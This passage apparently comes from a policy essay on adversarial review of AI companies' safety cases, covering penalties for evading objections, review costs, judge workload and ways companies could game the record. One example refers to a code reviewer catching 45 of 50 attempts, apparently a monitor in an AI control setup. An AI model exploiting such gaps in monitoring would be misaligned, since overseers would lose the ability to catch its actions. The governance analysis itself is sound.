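The simplest penalty follows from how Assurance 2.0 treats doubts. If a company hasn't answered an objection, it can't rely on the disputed part of its safety case. This may make little difference if the top claim has other support, but if it has none, the company has to wait or change its plans. The penalty is therefore greatest where the unanswered objection matters most, without anyone having to calculate a fine.

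When a company deliberately conceals unresolved problems, as Haddon-Cave found that BAE had done, fines and personal penalties for the people who signed the safety case seem reasonable. Nobody should be punished for an honest mistake, or for accepting a doubt that the company openly explained, even if that decision later turns out badly. Otherwise lawyers will advise companies not to admit any doubts.

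Companies also have to lose more by evading an objection than by answering it candidly. If admitting a weakness means two weeks of extra testing, and the judge recognises only half of all evasive replies, the delay for a detected evasion has to be longer than four weeks. Otherwise evading would delay the company no more, on average, than admitting the weakness. If the judge recognised nine out of ten evasive replies, a little over two weeks would be enough, so a regulator with better judges could use milder penalties.

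### What it would cost

Answering and judging nine objections would take roughly eight person-months, twice the effort of the DeepMind review. This assumes that the company spends two person-weeks on each objection, or 90 working days in total. It also assumes that each critic spends two days on a rejoinder and each of three judges spends two days on every objection, which adds another 72 days. The company's share is about 720 hours, less than a fifth of what applicants spent on an average contested nuclear licence. Large new experiments would take more time, though the company arguably should have done some of them anyway.

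AI companies could easily afford this, but finding the judges would be harder. If five companies each published four risk reports a year, judging would take 1,080 working days a year, or full-time work for about five people. The judges would need to understand frontier AI without working for the companies that build it, and few such people exist. The workload should fall after the first few rounds, because many objections will come up again and the judges can start from their earlier rulings.

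### How companies could game the record

If a company has its own AI write the replies, the executive who signs them might not understand them. Barrett and colleagues propose requiring the person who makes the decision to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. A judge could ask the executive, for example, how the decision would change if the code reviewer had caught only 45 of the 50 attempts. The researchers have devised such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unclear how well they work, and executives could rehearse for them.

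A company could also avoid giving real answers by accepting many small doubts. It might accept 20 and estimate that each adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Each is well below a limit of 1%, but if they are independent, together they add about 2%. The record should therefore include a running total, and the judge should check it against the limit before allowing the company to accept another doubt.

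A company could also arrange for a friendly expert to submit a weak version of a damaging objection and then declare the company's answer satisfactory. If a critic later raised a stronger version, the company would say it had already answered the objection. To prevent this, other experts should be able to add a reply to any exchange, and a new argument or new evidence should be enough to reopen it.

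The hardest bad answer to catch is one that is clear and relevant but rests on a false fact. The Nimrod safety case may have misled its own writers in this way. Judges can't verify everything, but they could pick a few factual statements from each record at random and check them against the system itself. Anyone who had checked the statement about fire suppression would have opened a panel on a Nimrod and found no suppression system there.
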